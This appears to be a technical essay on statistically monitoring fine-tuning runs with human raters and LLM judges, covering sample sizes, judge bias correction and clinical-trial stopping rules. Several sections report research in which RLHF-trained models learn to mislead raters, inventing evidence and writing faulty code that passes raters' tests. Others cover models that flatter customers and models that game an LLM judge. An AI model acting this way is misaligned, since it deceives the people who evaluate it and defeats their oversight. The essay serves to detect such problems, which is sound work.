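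Adding more measures widens the gap. In one of their simulations, a model was slightly worse than allowed on one of 32 parts of a test. The harm-seeking rule released it in 99.7% of trials, compared with 92.7% when the test had only one part, because keeping false alarms rare across 32 parts requires stronger evidence of harm on each. The non-inferiority rule released the model in 2.6% of trials. It needs no such adjustment, because the model must pass every part.

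Proving safety takes many test examples, though. When Zhang, Wu and Qian tried their procedure on real models that recognise handwritten digits, it kept the old model every time, even in a set of runs where average accuracy had improved, because there were too few test examples to rule out a decline on each part. A fine-tuning team with a small budget would likewise halt nearly every healthy run. Each harm measure it adds makes this worse, which is a good reason to keep the list short.

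For routine looks during a run, the team can usually wait to stop until the data show a decline, because if it misses one it can still roll back, and it will look again. Non-inferiority is the better standard when a mistake would be hard to undo, such as before releasing the model or deleting the checkpoints the team might roll back to. It also suits decisions to resume after an alarm, and harms such as unsafe advice, where even a small increase is serious. If the data neither show a decline nor rule one out, the team can collect more judgements, but it shouldn't treat the result as evidence that the models are equal, a mistake Lee warns against.

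A non-inferiority test also needs especially careful raters, because careless measurement makes two treatments look alike, which counts as success. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of patients switch to the other treatment, the chance of a false claim of non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to 8–10%. Tired raters have the same effect. If they choose at random on half the prompts, a true win rate of 42% appears as 46%, which is above the 45% limit.

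A trial meant to show that a drug is better has a built-in check, as *Through the looking glass* explains, because an insensitive trial fails to find a benefit. A non-inferiority trial has no such check, so EMA recommends adding a placebo group where ethics allow. A fine-tuning team can do the same without ethical difficulty by mixing in some comparisons between the reference and the starting model. If raters no longer notice that the reference is clearly better, their verdict on the new checkpoint is uninformative. This check requires a reference already shown to be better than the starting model. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* notes more generally that showing one unproven treatment to be no worse than another teaches us little.

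### When raters approve of worse answers

Human approval is also a proxy for true performance. A model fine-tuned to score well on a reward model trained on people's choices may become better at producing answers that look correct but aren't. The win rate would then rise along with the proxy reward, and interim human evaluations would miss the decline in true performance.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two models of about 7 billion parameters. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and wrote an argument for its choice. The other wrote programs. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers through the freelancing website Upwork and gave them the passage and three minutes to decide which option was right. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether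 a program was correct, and could run their own tests. Each task used 250 questions with known answers. Raters did not know whether an answer came from before or after training, and none saw the same question twice.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
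| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The raters spent at least as long on the later answers, so lack of effort does not explain the result. The trained reading model invented convincing evidence, and some of the faulty programs passed every test the raters wrote. A team relying on rater approval would have thought all three runs were going well.

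Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), found serious problems in Wen and colleagues' training set-up. The code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of them no longer contained the information needed to answer the question. The reward model never saw the passages, so it could reward only how plausible an argument sounded. Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full text, switched to a newer language model and made some smaller changes. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original set-up.

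Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three experiments and did not rerun the human study. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people. Wen and colleagues told them that the missing information was deliberate, since real raters often cannot check everything either, but the original paper does not mention this. The criticism greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF misleads raters, but the human measurements still show that raters with limited time may fail to notice when a model has learned to argue well for wrong answers. The dispute suggests making sure before the run that the grader receives enough information to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

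Later work found the problem with a different kind of reward. In the shopping experiments in *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a language model played the customer and rated the assistant straight after the conversation. As training went on, satisfaction rose while the value of the purchases fell. The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of two assistants, one trained on immediate ratings and the other on ratings the simulated customer gave after learning something about how the purchase had turned out. People's immediate satisfaction was almost the same for both, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once they learned whether the product met their needs, the ratings were 2.65 and 3.71, and 64% of people regretted their decision with the first assistant, compared with 23% with the second. *Machine Bullshit* used models from the same project, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

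The easiest improvement these results suggest is to tell raters what happened, or at least give them the facts, before they judge. Raters of a shopping assistant would see the product data, and raters of a coding assistant would see the results of thorough tests.

More time and expertise should also help. Raters in Wen and colleagues' study had three minutes with passages of about 5,000 tokens, which take roughly 15 minutes to read. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. But the study did not vary the raters' skill or time, so it cannot show how much either would have helped. Long sessions can also tire raters, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that tired overseers may approve an explanation because it is fluent, and that training on their approvals can then teach a model to exploit them. Monitoring judgements should therefore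 stay out of the training data and ideally come from people who did not train the reward model.

Teams can also divide a hard judgement into smaller ones. To judge a long medical answer, they can ask one rater whether each cited source exists, another whether it supports the claim, and a doctor whether the advice is safe. Wen and colleagues list this approach alongside AI-written critiques and debates between models, but note that researchers have rarely tested these methods on errors that are actually misleading.

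The most direct safeguard is to include questions with known answers at every look and count how often raters approve a wrong answer. To compare two checkpoints fairly, Wen and colleagues calculated this rate only on questions that both had got wrong, and a monitoring team can do the same. This check works only for tasks with checkable answers, so it cannot replace the win rate. But if raters approve a growing share of wrong answers as training continues, a steady or rising win rate is no longer a good reason to continue.

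## How many human judgements a checkpoint needs, and what they cost

A team needs about 260 human judgements to detect that the win rate has fallen to 40%, and about 6,600 to detect that it has fallen to 48%. The cost of each interim check therefore depends mostly on the smallest decline the team wants to detect.

### Sample size for one look

Suppose raters make n independent judgements, each scored 1 if the rater prefers the new checkpoint and 0 if they prefer the reference. If the true win rate is p, the observed win rate has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For win rates between 40% and 60%, this is within about 2% of 0.5/√n, which is accurate enough to use instead.

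A harm rule stops the run when the observed win rate is far enough below 50%. Placing the stopping line z_α = 1.96 standard errors below 50% limits the risk of a false halt to 2.5%. But a checkpoint whose true win rate sat exactly on that line would escape half the time. To catch a decline 90% of the time, the true win rate must lie a further z_β = 1.28 standard errors below the line. Together the two distances span the gap between 50% and p:

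0.5 − p = (z_α + z_β) × 0.5/√n

Solving for n gives the sample size:

n = 0.25(z_α + z_β)² / (p − 0.5)²

| True win rate to detect | 2.5% false halts, 10% missed declines | 2.5% false halts, 20% missed declines | 5% false halts, 20% missed declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 263 | 196 | 155 |
| 45% | 1,050 | 785 | 620 |
| 47% | 2,920 | 2,180 | 1,720 |
| 48% | 6,570 | 4,910 | 3,860 |

Detecting a decline half as large costs four times as much. The standard error must also halve, which takes four times as many judgements because it shrinks with the square root of their number. Accepting higher error rates affects the cost much less. The loosest rates in the table still require about 60% as many judgements as the strictest.

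The formula works equally well for win rates above 50%. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) calculated in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* that they needed 114 observations to detect a win rate of 65% with the error rates in the first column, and the formula gives 117. All these figures are for a single look, and a plan with several looks needs somewhat more observations.

The harm rule misses most moderate declines when the sample is small. With 100 judgements, it would detect a true win rate of 45% only 17% of the time, compared with 61% of the time with 500.

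Careless rating is expensive for the same reason. If raters click at random on a fifth of the prompts, a true win rate of 45% appears as 46%, and the team needs about 1,640 judgements instead of 1,050. Paying careful raters 50% more per judgement would cost less in total.

Ties have a milder effect. They make the judgements vary less, so the formula slightly overestimates how many are needed. If a fifth of the comparisons are ties, about 840 judgements are enough to detect an overall win rate of 45%.

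### Several ratings of the same prompt

The formula assumes that every judgement is independent. Two ratings of the same pair of answers are not, because one answer may be plainly better and both raters will notice. If each prompt receives m ratings and any two of them have correlation ρ, the team must multiply the sample size by the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

If each prompt gets five ratings and the correlation between ratings of the same prompt is 0.2, the design effect is 1.8. Detecting a 45% win rate then takes about 1,890 ratings on 378 prompts, compared with 1,050 ratings with one rating per prompt. New prompts are cheap for a model to answer, so one rating per prompt is usually the best use of a rating budget. Repeated ratings make more sense when prompts are scarce, as with real legal cases, or when measuring how often raters agree. Their benefit soon levels off, though. At a correlation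 of 0.2, even an unlimited number of ratings on one prompt gives only as much information as five independent ratings.

The same calculation applies to raters. If one rater supplies 105 judgements and that rater's tastes create a correlation of 0.01 among them, the design effect is about 2. Lee worked out the extreme case, in which all the judgements belong to one correlated group. A correlation of 0.0001 raised the requirement from 1,051 to 1,174 judgements, and at 0.001 no number was enough. A team should therefore spread the judgements for each look over many raters and limit how many each rater makes.

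### How large the differences are in practice

Lee applied the formula to existing collections of human preferences. In Chatbot Arena, 34 pairs of models had at least 200 judgements that were not ties. Their median margin was 32 percentage points from an even split, which takes only 26 judgements to detect. But six pairs were within 10 points of even, and their median margin of 7.2 points takes about 500. On MT-Bench, three of 15 pairs were that close, and their median margin of 3.7 points takes nearly 1,900. In a collection of code comparisons, 27 of 66 pairs were within 10 points, even though raters could run the programs. That proportion is less reliable because some pairs had as few as ten judgements.

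These were mostly comparisons between different models. Two checkpoints from the same run are likely to be more alike, so a monitoring team should expect its own comparisons to be among the close pairs.

Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 judgements to estimate the margin, and from it the sample size. In the paper's example, a pilot of 50 gives a win rate of 56%, which implies about 730 judgements. That win rate is far too uncertain to set the sample size, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 42% to 70%. The smallest decline that matters, which the team has already chosen, is a better basis for a harm rule's sample size. A pilot is still useful for estimating the tie rate, the time per judgement and the agreement between raters.

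Verma shows how too few test items can mislead a team. During training, the search model answered about 36 questions from each of several sets of factual questions. At step 750 it scored 66.7% on one set and 41.7% on another. With 500 questions from each set, the scores fell to 55.6% and 35.0%, and checkpoints of similar quality changed places in the ranking, though the best version of the training recipe stayed best. Some of the drop was probably the winner's curse, because Verma had chosen step 750 for its high scores.

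With 36 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 16 points. With 500, the margin is 4.4 points. The difference between two such scores has a margin of 6.2 points if the checkpoints answer separate sets of questions, so 500 questions would not reliably separate checkpoints 5 points apart, although Verma considers that number enough.

A larger sample also cannot correct for a change in procedure. The same model averaged about 23% in a second evaluation with 500 questions per set, compared with 31% in the first. Verma has not found the cause, but lists differences in the questions, the search system and how answers were extracted among the possibilities.

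### Getting more from each judgement

Giving both checkpoints the same prompts removes the variation caused by some prompts being harder than others. Side-by-side comparisons do this automatically. Using the same prompts matters more for the harm measures, where raters mark each answer separately. If false claims rose from 10% of answers to 13%, and each checkpoint had different prompts, the team would need about 2,370 answers from each to detect the change at the strictest error rates in the table.

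With shared prompts, only those on which exactly one checkpoint makes a false claim affect the difference. If the new checkpoint alone fails on a share b of prompts and the reference alone fails on a share c, the number of prompts is about

n = (z_α + z_β)²(b + c) / (b − c)²

With b = 7% and c = 4%, the team needs about 1,280 prompts.

Rare harms still take many prompts to detect. With b = 1.5% and c = 0.5%, detecting a 1-point rise in unsafe advice takes about 2,100 prompts. Using prompts that provoke unsafe advice from both checkpoints five times as often would reduce this to about 420. The result would then describe behaviour on those prompts rather than in everyday use, so the team would have to set its margin to match.

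For the overall win rate, the evidence that curated prompts help is mixed. When Lee sampled 100 judgements per pair, the median difference was 9.3 standard errors on MT-Bench, which uses curated prompts, and 6.1 in the Arena. But across all pairs with enough data, the median margin was slightly smaller on MT-Bench (28.5 points) than in the Arena (32.1). Lee also tested a two-stage method that collects judgements on a few examples of every type of prompt, then concentrates on the types with the largest differences. It raised the average chance of detecting a difference from 6.7% to 8.1% on MT-Bench but did not help in the Arena. Sampling each type of prompt in proportion to its real use is therefore a sensible default.

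If both checkpoints give exactly the same answer, software can record a tie without showing it to a rater, which saves a judgement without changing what the team measures. If this happens on 40% of prompts, as it might when answers are short labels, detecting an overall win rate of 45% takes about 630 prompts, of which raters judge only 378. A team can also stop rating a checkpoint early once the result is clear, if its stopping boundary allows for the extra checks.

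### Correcting an automatic judge with a small human sample

A language model can compare thousands of pairs of answers for little money, but its preferences may differ from people's. Ansari and colleagues had eight models answer 620 medical questions and then rank all eight answers without being told which model wrote which. Every model favoured its own answers, placing them on average 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models did. When an automatic judge compares two checkpoints of one model, this bias may partly cancel out, but not if training has made the newer checkpoint write more like the judge.

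A judge that often agrees with people can still be seriously biased. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that a judge that agrees with people on a share r of comparisons can misstate the win rate by as much as 1 − r. With 85% agreement, the judge's win rate could be 15 points too high or too low if all its errors favoured the same checkpoint.

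Prediction-powered inference uses a small human sample to measure the judge's bias and remove it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out the general method. The automatic judge compares N pairs of answers. People and the judge both compare a further n pairs, drawn at random from the same prompts and checkpoints. The estimated win rate is

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(X̃ᵢ) + (1/n) Σ [Yⱼ − f(Xⱼ)]

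The judge's verdict f and the human verdict Y are each 1 for a win by the new checkpoint, 0 for a loss and ½ for a tie. The first sum covers the N pairs X̃ that only the judge compared. The second covers the n pairs X that people also compared, and it corrects for the judge's average error. The standard error is √(Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n), so when N is very large, precision depends on how closely the judge matches people on individual pairs.

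Suppose the judge gives the new checkpoint a win rate of 54% on 5,000 pairs. On another 400 pairs, the win rate is 55% according to the judge and 48% according to human raters. The judge overestimates the win rate by 7 points on those 400 pairs, so the corrected win rate is 54 − 7 = 47%. If the judge and the raters agree on 85% of pairs, the corrected win rate has a standard error of 2.0 points, compared with 2.5 points using the human judgements alone.

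A weaker judge can make matters worse. In the human preference data that *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) examined, a language model agreed with people on 68% of comparisons. At that rate, the standard error in the example would be 2.9 points, and the team would do better to ignore the judge. *PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by giving the judge an adjustable weight λ:

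θ̂ = Ȳ + λ(f̄_N − f̄_n)

Here Ȳ is the human win rate on the n shared pairs, f̄_n is the judge's win rate on those pairs, and f̄_N is its win rate on the other N pairs. Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the original estimate. The best value depends on how strongly the judge's verdicts correlate with the human ones, and the team can calculate it from the shared pairs. In the example with 85% agreement, it is about 0.66, which gives a win rate of 47.3% with a standard error of 1.8 points. The 400 human judgements combined with the judge's verdicts are then as precise as about 750 human judgements alone. With 68% agreement, they are as precise as about 460.

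Dorner and colleagues showed that no unbiased correction of this kind can increase the effective number of human judgements by more than a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is now the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. When the win rate is near 50% and the judge's errors are balanced, ρ is about 2a − 1, where a is the agreement rate. Detecting a 45% win rate would then take about 910 human judgements if the judge agrees with people 68% of the time, 540 at 85% and 380 at 90%, however many pairs the judge compares.

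Their best-known result sets a stricter limit of at most a twofold saving when the judge's agreement rate is no higher than the score of the model under test. This limit rarely applies to a win rate near 50%, because any useful judge agrees with people more often than that. But in their MT-Bench data, with GPT-4 as the judge, the possible saving was still below twofold for every model. A team should probably plan for a saving of less than twofold until it has measured its own judge.

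Even a reliable correction may be too imprecise for monitoring. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), the corrected intervals contained the true win rate about as often as they should have, but averaged 27 to 30 points wide. A team also cannot gradually stop using human raters. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) proves that if the chance of asking a person shrinks towards zero, the estimates stop improving at the usual rate, even when the automatic judge never changes. The correction can only make the judge agree with the raters, so if the raters approve of wrong answers, the corrected win rate will reflect the same mistake.

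### Why a correction from an old checkpoint can fail

Measuring the judge's bias once, at the start of the run, and subtracting the same amount at every look fails if the model learns to produce answers that the judge overrates. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics problems and rewarded them for answers that a language model judge accepted as correct without seeing the answer key. Wang fitted each judge's scoring scale on answers from the start of training and then left it unchanged.

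The table covers a model with 500 million parameters, tested on 200 new problems. The last column gives the accuracy a team would estimate at step 150 by subtracting the judge's bias at step 0.

| Judge | True accuracy, step 0 to step 150 | Answers the judge accepted | Estimate at step 150 with the old correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 33% to 9% | 68% to 100% | 65% |
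| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 33% to 25% | 57% to 91% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 33% to 30% | 60% to 88% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 33% to 33% | 47% to 58% | 44% |

With the 3-billion-parameter judge, the old correction would make accuracy appear to have doubled when it had fallen by a quarter. The judge overestimated accuracy by 24 points at step 0 and by 66 points at step 150. The accepted errors could be subtle. In one answer from a larger model, every step was right until the end, where the model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

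This is close to a worst case, because each judge also supplied the training reward. A judge kept out of training should be harder to exploit, but it may share weaknesses with the reward model. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a judge designed to give accurate probabilities scored 25,600 answers per run from a model in training, and its average score never exceeded the model's true accuracy. A judge's bias therefore does not always grow, but the researchers needed an answer key to find that out.

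A correction can also fail when nobody has trained against the judge. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions. The correction in this case was the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which comes from medical testing:

true accuracy = (share accepted + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Fiedler measured these rates on one model's answers and used them to correct the scores of both models. One model was really 4.8 points more accurate than the other, but the corrected estimate put it 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49). The judge was much worse at assessing one model's answers than the other's, and the correction's small denominator magnified the resulting error.

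Prediction-powered inference with separate human labels for each model identified the better model but overstated its lead, estimating it at 14.9 points (interval 5.9 to 23.7). Fresh labels greatly reduce the problem but cannot fully make up for a judge that barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

LLM judges can also lose accuracy as the models they judge improve. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges on older, weaker models' answers to mathematics problems. The judges were 0.9 to 6.2 points less accurate on answers from newer, stronger models, and retraining them on newer answers helped. *PromptOps* (2026) notes that agreement with people can fall simply because users start asking different things.

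Each checkpoint counts as a new model for the correction, so at every look the team should draw a random sample of the current comparisons, have people judge them, and calculate both the correction and λ from that sample alone. It should also record the judge's bias relative to human judgements each time. If that bias shifts steadily in favour of newer checkpoints, the model may be learning to produce outputs that the judge scores highly, and the team should investigate even if the corrected win rate has not crossed the boundary.

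### The price of a look and the cost of waiting

The main cost of a human judgement is the rater's time. The table applies the rating and reading times from Wen and colleagues' study to 1,050 judgements. It uses illustrative wages of $25 an hour for general readers and $100 for programmers, which a team should replace with real quotes. The last column assumes 20 raters who each work five hours a day.

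| Task | Minutes per judgement | Rater hours | Cost | Days to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skimming a long passage | 3 | 53 | $1,300 | 0.5 |
| Reading the whole passage | 15 | 263 | $6,600 | 2.6 |
| Checking a program | 10 | 175 | $17,500 | 1.8 |

These estimates are low because Wen and colleagues' raters judged one answer at a time, and comparing two takes longer. The estimates also exclude recruitment, training and quality checks.

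Whether a look is worth its cost depends partly on how much computing an early halt would save. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, the 320 GPU-days behind Stiennon and colleagues' larger model would cost about $23,000, and 64 GPUs would finish the run in five days. Suppose the team takes a look halfway through and thinks there is a 20% chance that the model has declined by then. With the fastest kind of rating, the result arrives half a day later, when about $9,100 of training remains. If the look detects 90% of declines, it would save 0.2 × 0.9 × $9,100, or about $1,600 on average, slightly more than the $1,300 it costs.

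If raters read every passage in full, the result would arrive just after the run ended, too late to save any computing. To avoid this, the team would have to recruit more raters, look earlier or pause the run. On a run with ten times as many processors, the fast look would save about $16,000 and still cost $1,300. A missed decline can also give users a worse model, so a look may be worth buying even when it costs more than the computing it saves.

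Training can usually continue while raters judge a saved checkpoint. The computing done during that time is wasted only if the model has declined, because the team will then roll back. If the team pauses, the processors sit idle either way, unless someone else can use them. Let q be the chance of a decline and s the share of the idle time that other work can fill. Continuing wastes an expected share q of the computing during the wait, and pausing wastes 1 − s, so pausing wastes less only when q is greater than 1 − s. If other projects could fill 90% of the idle time, the team should pause once it thinks the chance of a decline is above 10%. If nobody else can use the processors, it should keep training.

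## Stopping boundaries, harm rules and futility rules from clinical trials

Suppose raters compare one saved checkpoint with the reference 1,050 times, in five batches of 210, and the team recalculates the cumulative win rate after each batch. If the checkpoint is much worse, the team would like to know after the first batch rather than the last. Trial statisticians developed rules for stopping early in such cases in the 1970s and 1980s. Those rules apply here without adjustment because neither checkpoint changes while the ratings come in.

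### Why five looks need a stricter limit

The test statistic is the distance between the win rate and 50%, measured in standard errors:

Z = (win rate − 0.5) / (0.5/√n)

Here n is the number of judgements so far, and a negative Z means raters prefer the reference. If the checkpoints are equally good and the team looks once, Z is −1.96 or lower 2.5% of the time and 1.96 or higher another 2.5%.

By Pocock's figures, applying limits of ±1.96 after each of five batches raises the total risk of stopping when there is no real difference from 5% to about 14%. A harm rule set at −1.96 would therefore wrongly halt about 7% of the time instead of 2.5%.

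The 14% is lower than the 23% for five separate samples because each look includes the judgements from earlier looks. If one look uses a fraction s of the planned judgements and a later look uses a fraction t, their Z values have a correlation of √(s/t). For the fourth and fifth looks this is 0.89, so the fifth look adds little risk. When looks are far apart, the correlation is lower and the risk is higher. SISCER's *Interim Monitoring*, lecture notes from a summer institute at the University of Washington, gives an example with looks after 10 and 10,000 observations, where the chance of a false positive is almost 9.8%, compared with 8.3% for two equally spaced looks.

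The calculations are simpler with a second quantity, B = Z√t, where t is the fraction of planned judgements collected so far. B is proportional to wins minus losses. Each batch adds an independent amount, so B moves like a random walk. If θ is the average value of Z at the end, B has a mean of θt and a variance of t. As SISCER explains, averages, proportions and survival times all behave this way in large samples, so boundaries developed for drug trials also work for win rates.

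### Three boundaries for five looks

The table gives the size of Z at which the team would stop under each of three well-known boundaries. The win rate at which a harm rule would halt fine-tuning is in brackets. Each boundary limits the risk of a false halt to 2.5% over all five looks.

| Judgements so far | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming | Haybittle–Peto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 210 | 2.41 (41.7%) | 4.56 (34.3%) | 3.09 (39.3%) |
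| 420 | 2.41 (44.1%) | 3.23 (42.1%) | 3.09 (42.5%) |
| 630 | 2.41 (45.2%) | 2.63 (44.8%) | 3.09 (43.8%) |
| 840 | 2.41 (45.8%) | 2.28 (46.1%) | 3.09 (44.7%) |
| 1,050 | 2.41 (46.3%) | 2.04 (46.9%) | 2.03 (46.9%) |

Pocock used the same boundary at every look. With five two-sided tests and a total false-positive risk of 5%, a result crosses the boundary if its p-value is at or below 0.0158, a threshold that corresponds to a Z of 2.413.

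O'Brien and Fleming's boundary is 4.56 divided by the square root of the look number. This is the same as a constant boundary for B, so the team halts when the new checkpoint has lost 66 more comparisons than it has won, after any batch. With Pocock's boundary, the required excess of losses grows from 35 after the first batch to 78 after the fifth.

Haybittle and Peto's method requires very strong evidence at every look except the last. The version in the table allows a one-sided error of 0.1% at each of the first four looks, which leaves 2.1% for the fifth. The total cannot exceed 2.5%, regardless of how the team spaces the looks or how the results are correlated. Haybittle originally suggested a simpler rule, with a boundary of 3 at the interim looks and the usual 1.96 at the end. With five looks, this raises the one-sided error to at most 3.0%. Hopewell and colleagues quote a trial whose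 team made roughly yearly checks on this principle and did not adjust the final p-values.

The sudden drop in the limit at the end can give strange results, a problem that SISCER calls "reversal of fortune". Suppose the win rate is 45% after 840 judgements. Z is −2.90, which does not cross the limit, so the team continues. In the last batch, raters prefer the new checkpoint 51% of the time. This raises the overall win rate to 46.2% and moves Z to −2.47, but the limit is now −2.03, so the rule halts the run just after the checkpoint's best batch. O'Brien and Fleming's boundary would have avoided this by halting the run after the fourth batch.

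### What each boundary costs

A team that looks at the results several times needs a somewhat larger maximum sample to keep the same chance of detecting a decline, but it usually stops sooner if there is a decline. Zhang's *Early Stopping of Clinical Trials* gives the factors by which the maximum sample must grow for five looks, and the table applies them to a plan with a 90% chance of detecting a 45% win rate.

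| Plan | Maximum judgements | Average if the true win rate is 45% |
|---|---|---|
| One look | 1,050 | 1,050 |
| Five looks, O'Brien–Fleming | 1,080 | 790 |
| Five looks, Pocock | 1,270 | 710 |

If the checkpoint is as good as the reference, the team will nearly always collect the maximum number of judgements, so Pocock's boundary requires about 190 more than O'Brien and Fleming's. If the checkpoint is declining, Pocock's requires about 75 fewer. Based on the number of judgements alone, Pocock's is the better choice only if the team thinks the chance of a decline is above about 72%. If the team keeps to 1,050 judgements, its chance of detecting a 45% win rate drops to about 89% with O'Brien and Fleming's boundary and 83% with Pocock's.

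O'Brien and Fleming's boundary also requires only a slightly larger maximum sample for binary results, such as wins and losses. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* found that, with one interim look, the boundary kept error rates near their targets and raised the maximum sample from 500 to between 502 and 519.

O'Brien and Fleming's boundary can be slow to halt a run. If the true win rate is 40%, it has a less than 5% chance of halting the run after the first batch of 210 judgements, compared with 69% for Pocock's boundary and about 42% for Haybittle and Peto's. Its chance rises to about 80% after the second batch. Haybittle and Peto's boundary is the slowest of the three to catch smaller declines.

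Most trial designers prefer to accept the delay. Zhang points out that early trial data are often unreliable or unrepresentative, and the same may be true of a first batch from raters who are still learning the instructions. Pocock's boundary can also be awkward at the end of a trial. Pocock applied it to a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system. At the fifth look, tumours had shrunk in 31 of 59 patients on one combination and 23 of 67 on the other. Z was 2.06, which would have been significant in a single test but was below Pocock's boundary of 2.41, and Pocock called the difference interesting but inconclusive. The same Z would have just crossed O'Brien and Fleming's final boundary of 2.04. SISCER reports that Pocock advises against using the constant boundary.

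These objections matter less for a harm rule in fine-tuning, where the team wants early warning and does not need to convince a regulator with the final result. A compromise is also possible. Grayling, Wason and Mander (2017), in *Group Sequential Clinical Trial Designs for Normally Distributed Outcome Variables*, describe a family of boundaries that Wang and Tsiatis proposed:

boundary at look l of L = C(l/L)^(Ω − 0.5)

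Setting Ω to 0.5 gives Pocock's boundary, and setting it to 0 gives O'Brien and Fleming's. The constant C fixes the total error rate. With Ω = 0.3 and five looks, the boundary falls from 2.99 to 2.17. The team would halt after the first batch if the win rate were 39.7% or lower, and after the last if it were 46.7% or lower.

### Batches of unequal size

The Pocock and O'Brien-Fleming boundaries assume equal batches and a fixed number of looks, but raters may deliver 180 judgements one day and 260 the next. In 1983 Lan and DeMets proposed error spending, which allows batch sizes and the number of looks to vary. The team chooses a function α(t), which gives the total risk of a false halt allowed by the time a fraction t of the planned judgements has arrived. The function rises from zero to the full 2.5% at the end. At each look, software sets the boundary so that the added risk of a false halt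 equals the increase in α(t) since the last look.

Two common choices imitate the older boundaries:

O'Brien–Fleming type: α(t) = 2[1 − Φ(2.2414/√t)]

Pocock type: α(t) = 0.025 ln[1 + (e − 1)t]

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Halfway through the judgements, the first function has used only 0.15 of the 2.5 percentage points, while the second has used 1.55.

SISCER works through the first function for a trial with 200 expected deaths and looks after 58, 110 and 200 deaths, or 29%, 55% and 100% of the total. At the first look, α(0.29) is 0.003%, which gives a boundary of 4.00. By the second look, the total allowed is 0.25%. The second boundary is 2.81, which brings the chance of having crossed at either look up to that total. The third boundary is 1.97.

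The boundaries depend only on the fraction of the data collected by each look, so the same ones would suit 1,000 human judgements with looks after 290, 550 and 1,000. A harm rule would halt fine-tuning if the win rate were at or below 38.3% at the first look, 44.0% at the second or 46.9% at the third. The first boundary takes one line of code to compute, but later ones require simulation or numerical integration. *Programs for Computing Group Sequential Boundaries Using the Lan-DeMets Method* describes free software for this from the University of Wisconsin.

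Error spending does not require the team to fix the number of looks in advance, though SISCER still recommends doing so. But the timing of the looks must not depend on the results. If a team orders another look after 50 more judgements because the win rate is just above the limit, it can no longer rely on the 2.5%.

### Why harm rules are often looser

In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), an interim look revealed harm that nobody expected. The patients had survived heart attacks and had irregular heartbeats, which earlier research had linked to a higher risk of death. Three drugs suppressed the irregular beats, so many doctors assumed the drugs would save lives. Suppressing the beats was a proxy for survival, much as a reward model's score is a proxy for quality.

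According to SISCER, some doctors thought it unethical to withhold the drugs, and the investigators proposed a one-sided test for benefit at the 5% level. The monitoring board reduced this to 2.5% and added a harm boundary, also at 2.5%. Its error-spending rule released half of each 2.5% steadily during the trial and kept the other half for the end.

In September 1988, 19 of 571 patients in one group had died suddenly or suffered a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 576 in the other. Z was −3.43, which would have crossed the new plan's harm boundary of −3.22, but that plan was not yet in force. The board had chosen not to know which group was taking the drugs, and it decided to continue the trial regardless of which group it was. By April 1989 the counts were 35 and 13, and Z was −3.22, past the boundary of −2.97. The board then learned that the group with 35 events was taking the drugs.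 It ruled out mislabelled pills and faulty randomisation, and stopped the use of two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide.

The two groups had 16 and 10 new events between those meetings, a much smaller imbalance than the earlier 19 to 3. The first look probably overestimated the danger, although the direction of the difference was correct.

CAST's boundaries for harm and benefit were symmetrical. For CAST II, which tested the third drug, moricizine, the board raised the significance level for harm to 5% and kept 2.5% for benefit. In the first two weeks of treatment, patients on moricizine had 15 events and the other group had 3, and the trial ended. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* notes that the drugs suppressed the irregular beats, even though more of the patients taking them died.

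The case for a looser harm rule is that the two errors have different consequences. If investigators wrongly conclude that a drug works, doctors may give it to thousands of people it cannot help. If they wrongly stop for harm, they may lose a useful drug, but the patients in the trial are no longer at risk from it. Investigators also need less evidence to stop for harm, since doctors have little reason to use a drug that has shown no benefit and may be dangerous. *Futility, Efficacy, and Safety*, an online textbook chapter, goes further and argues that a board should be free to stop for safety on medical judgement alone, even if the data have not crossed any boundary.

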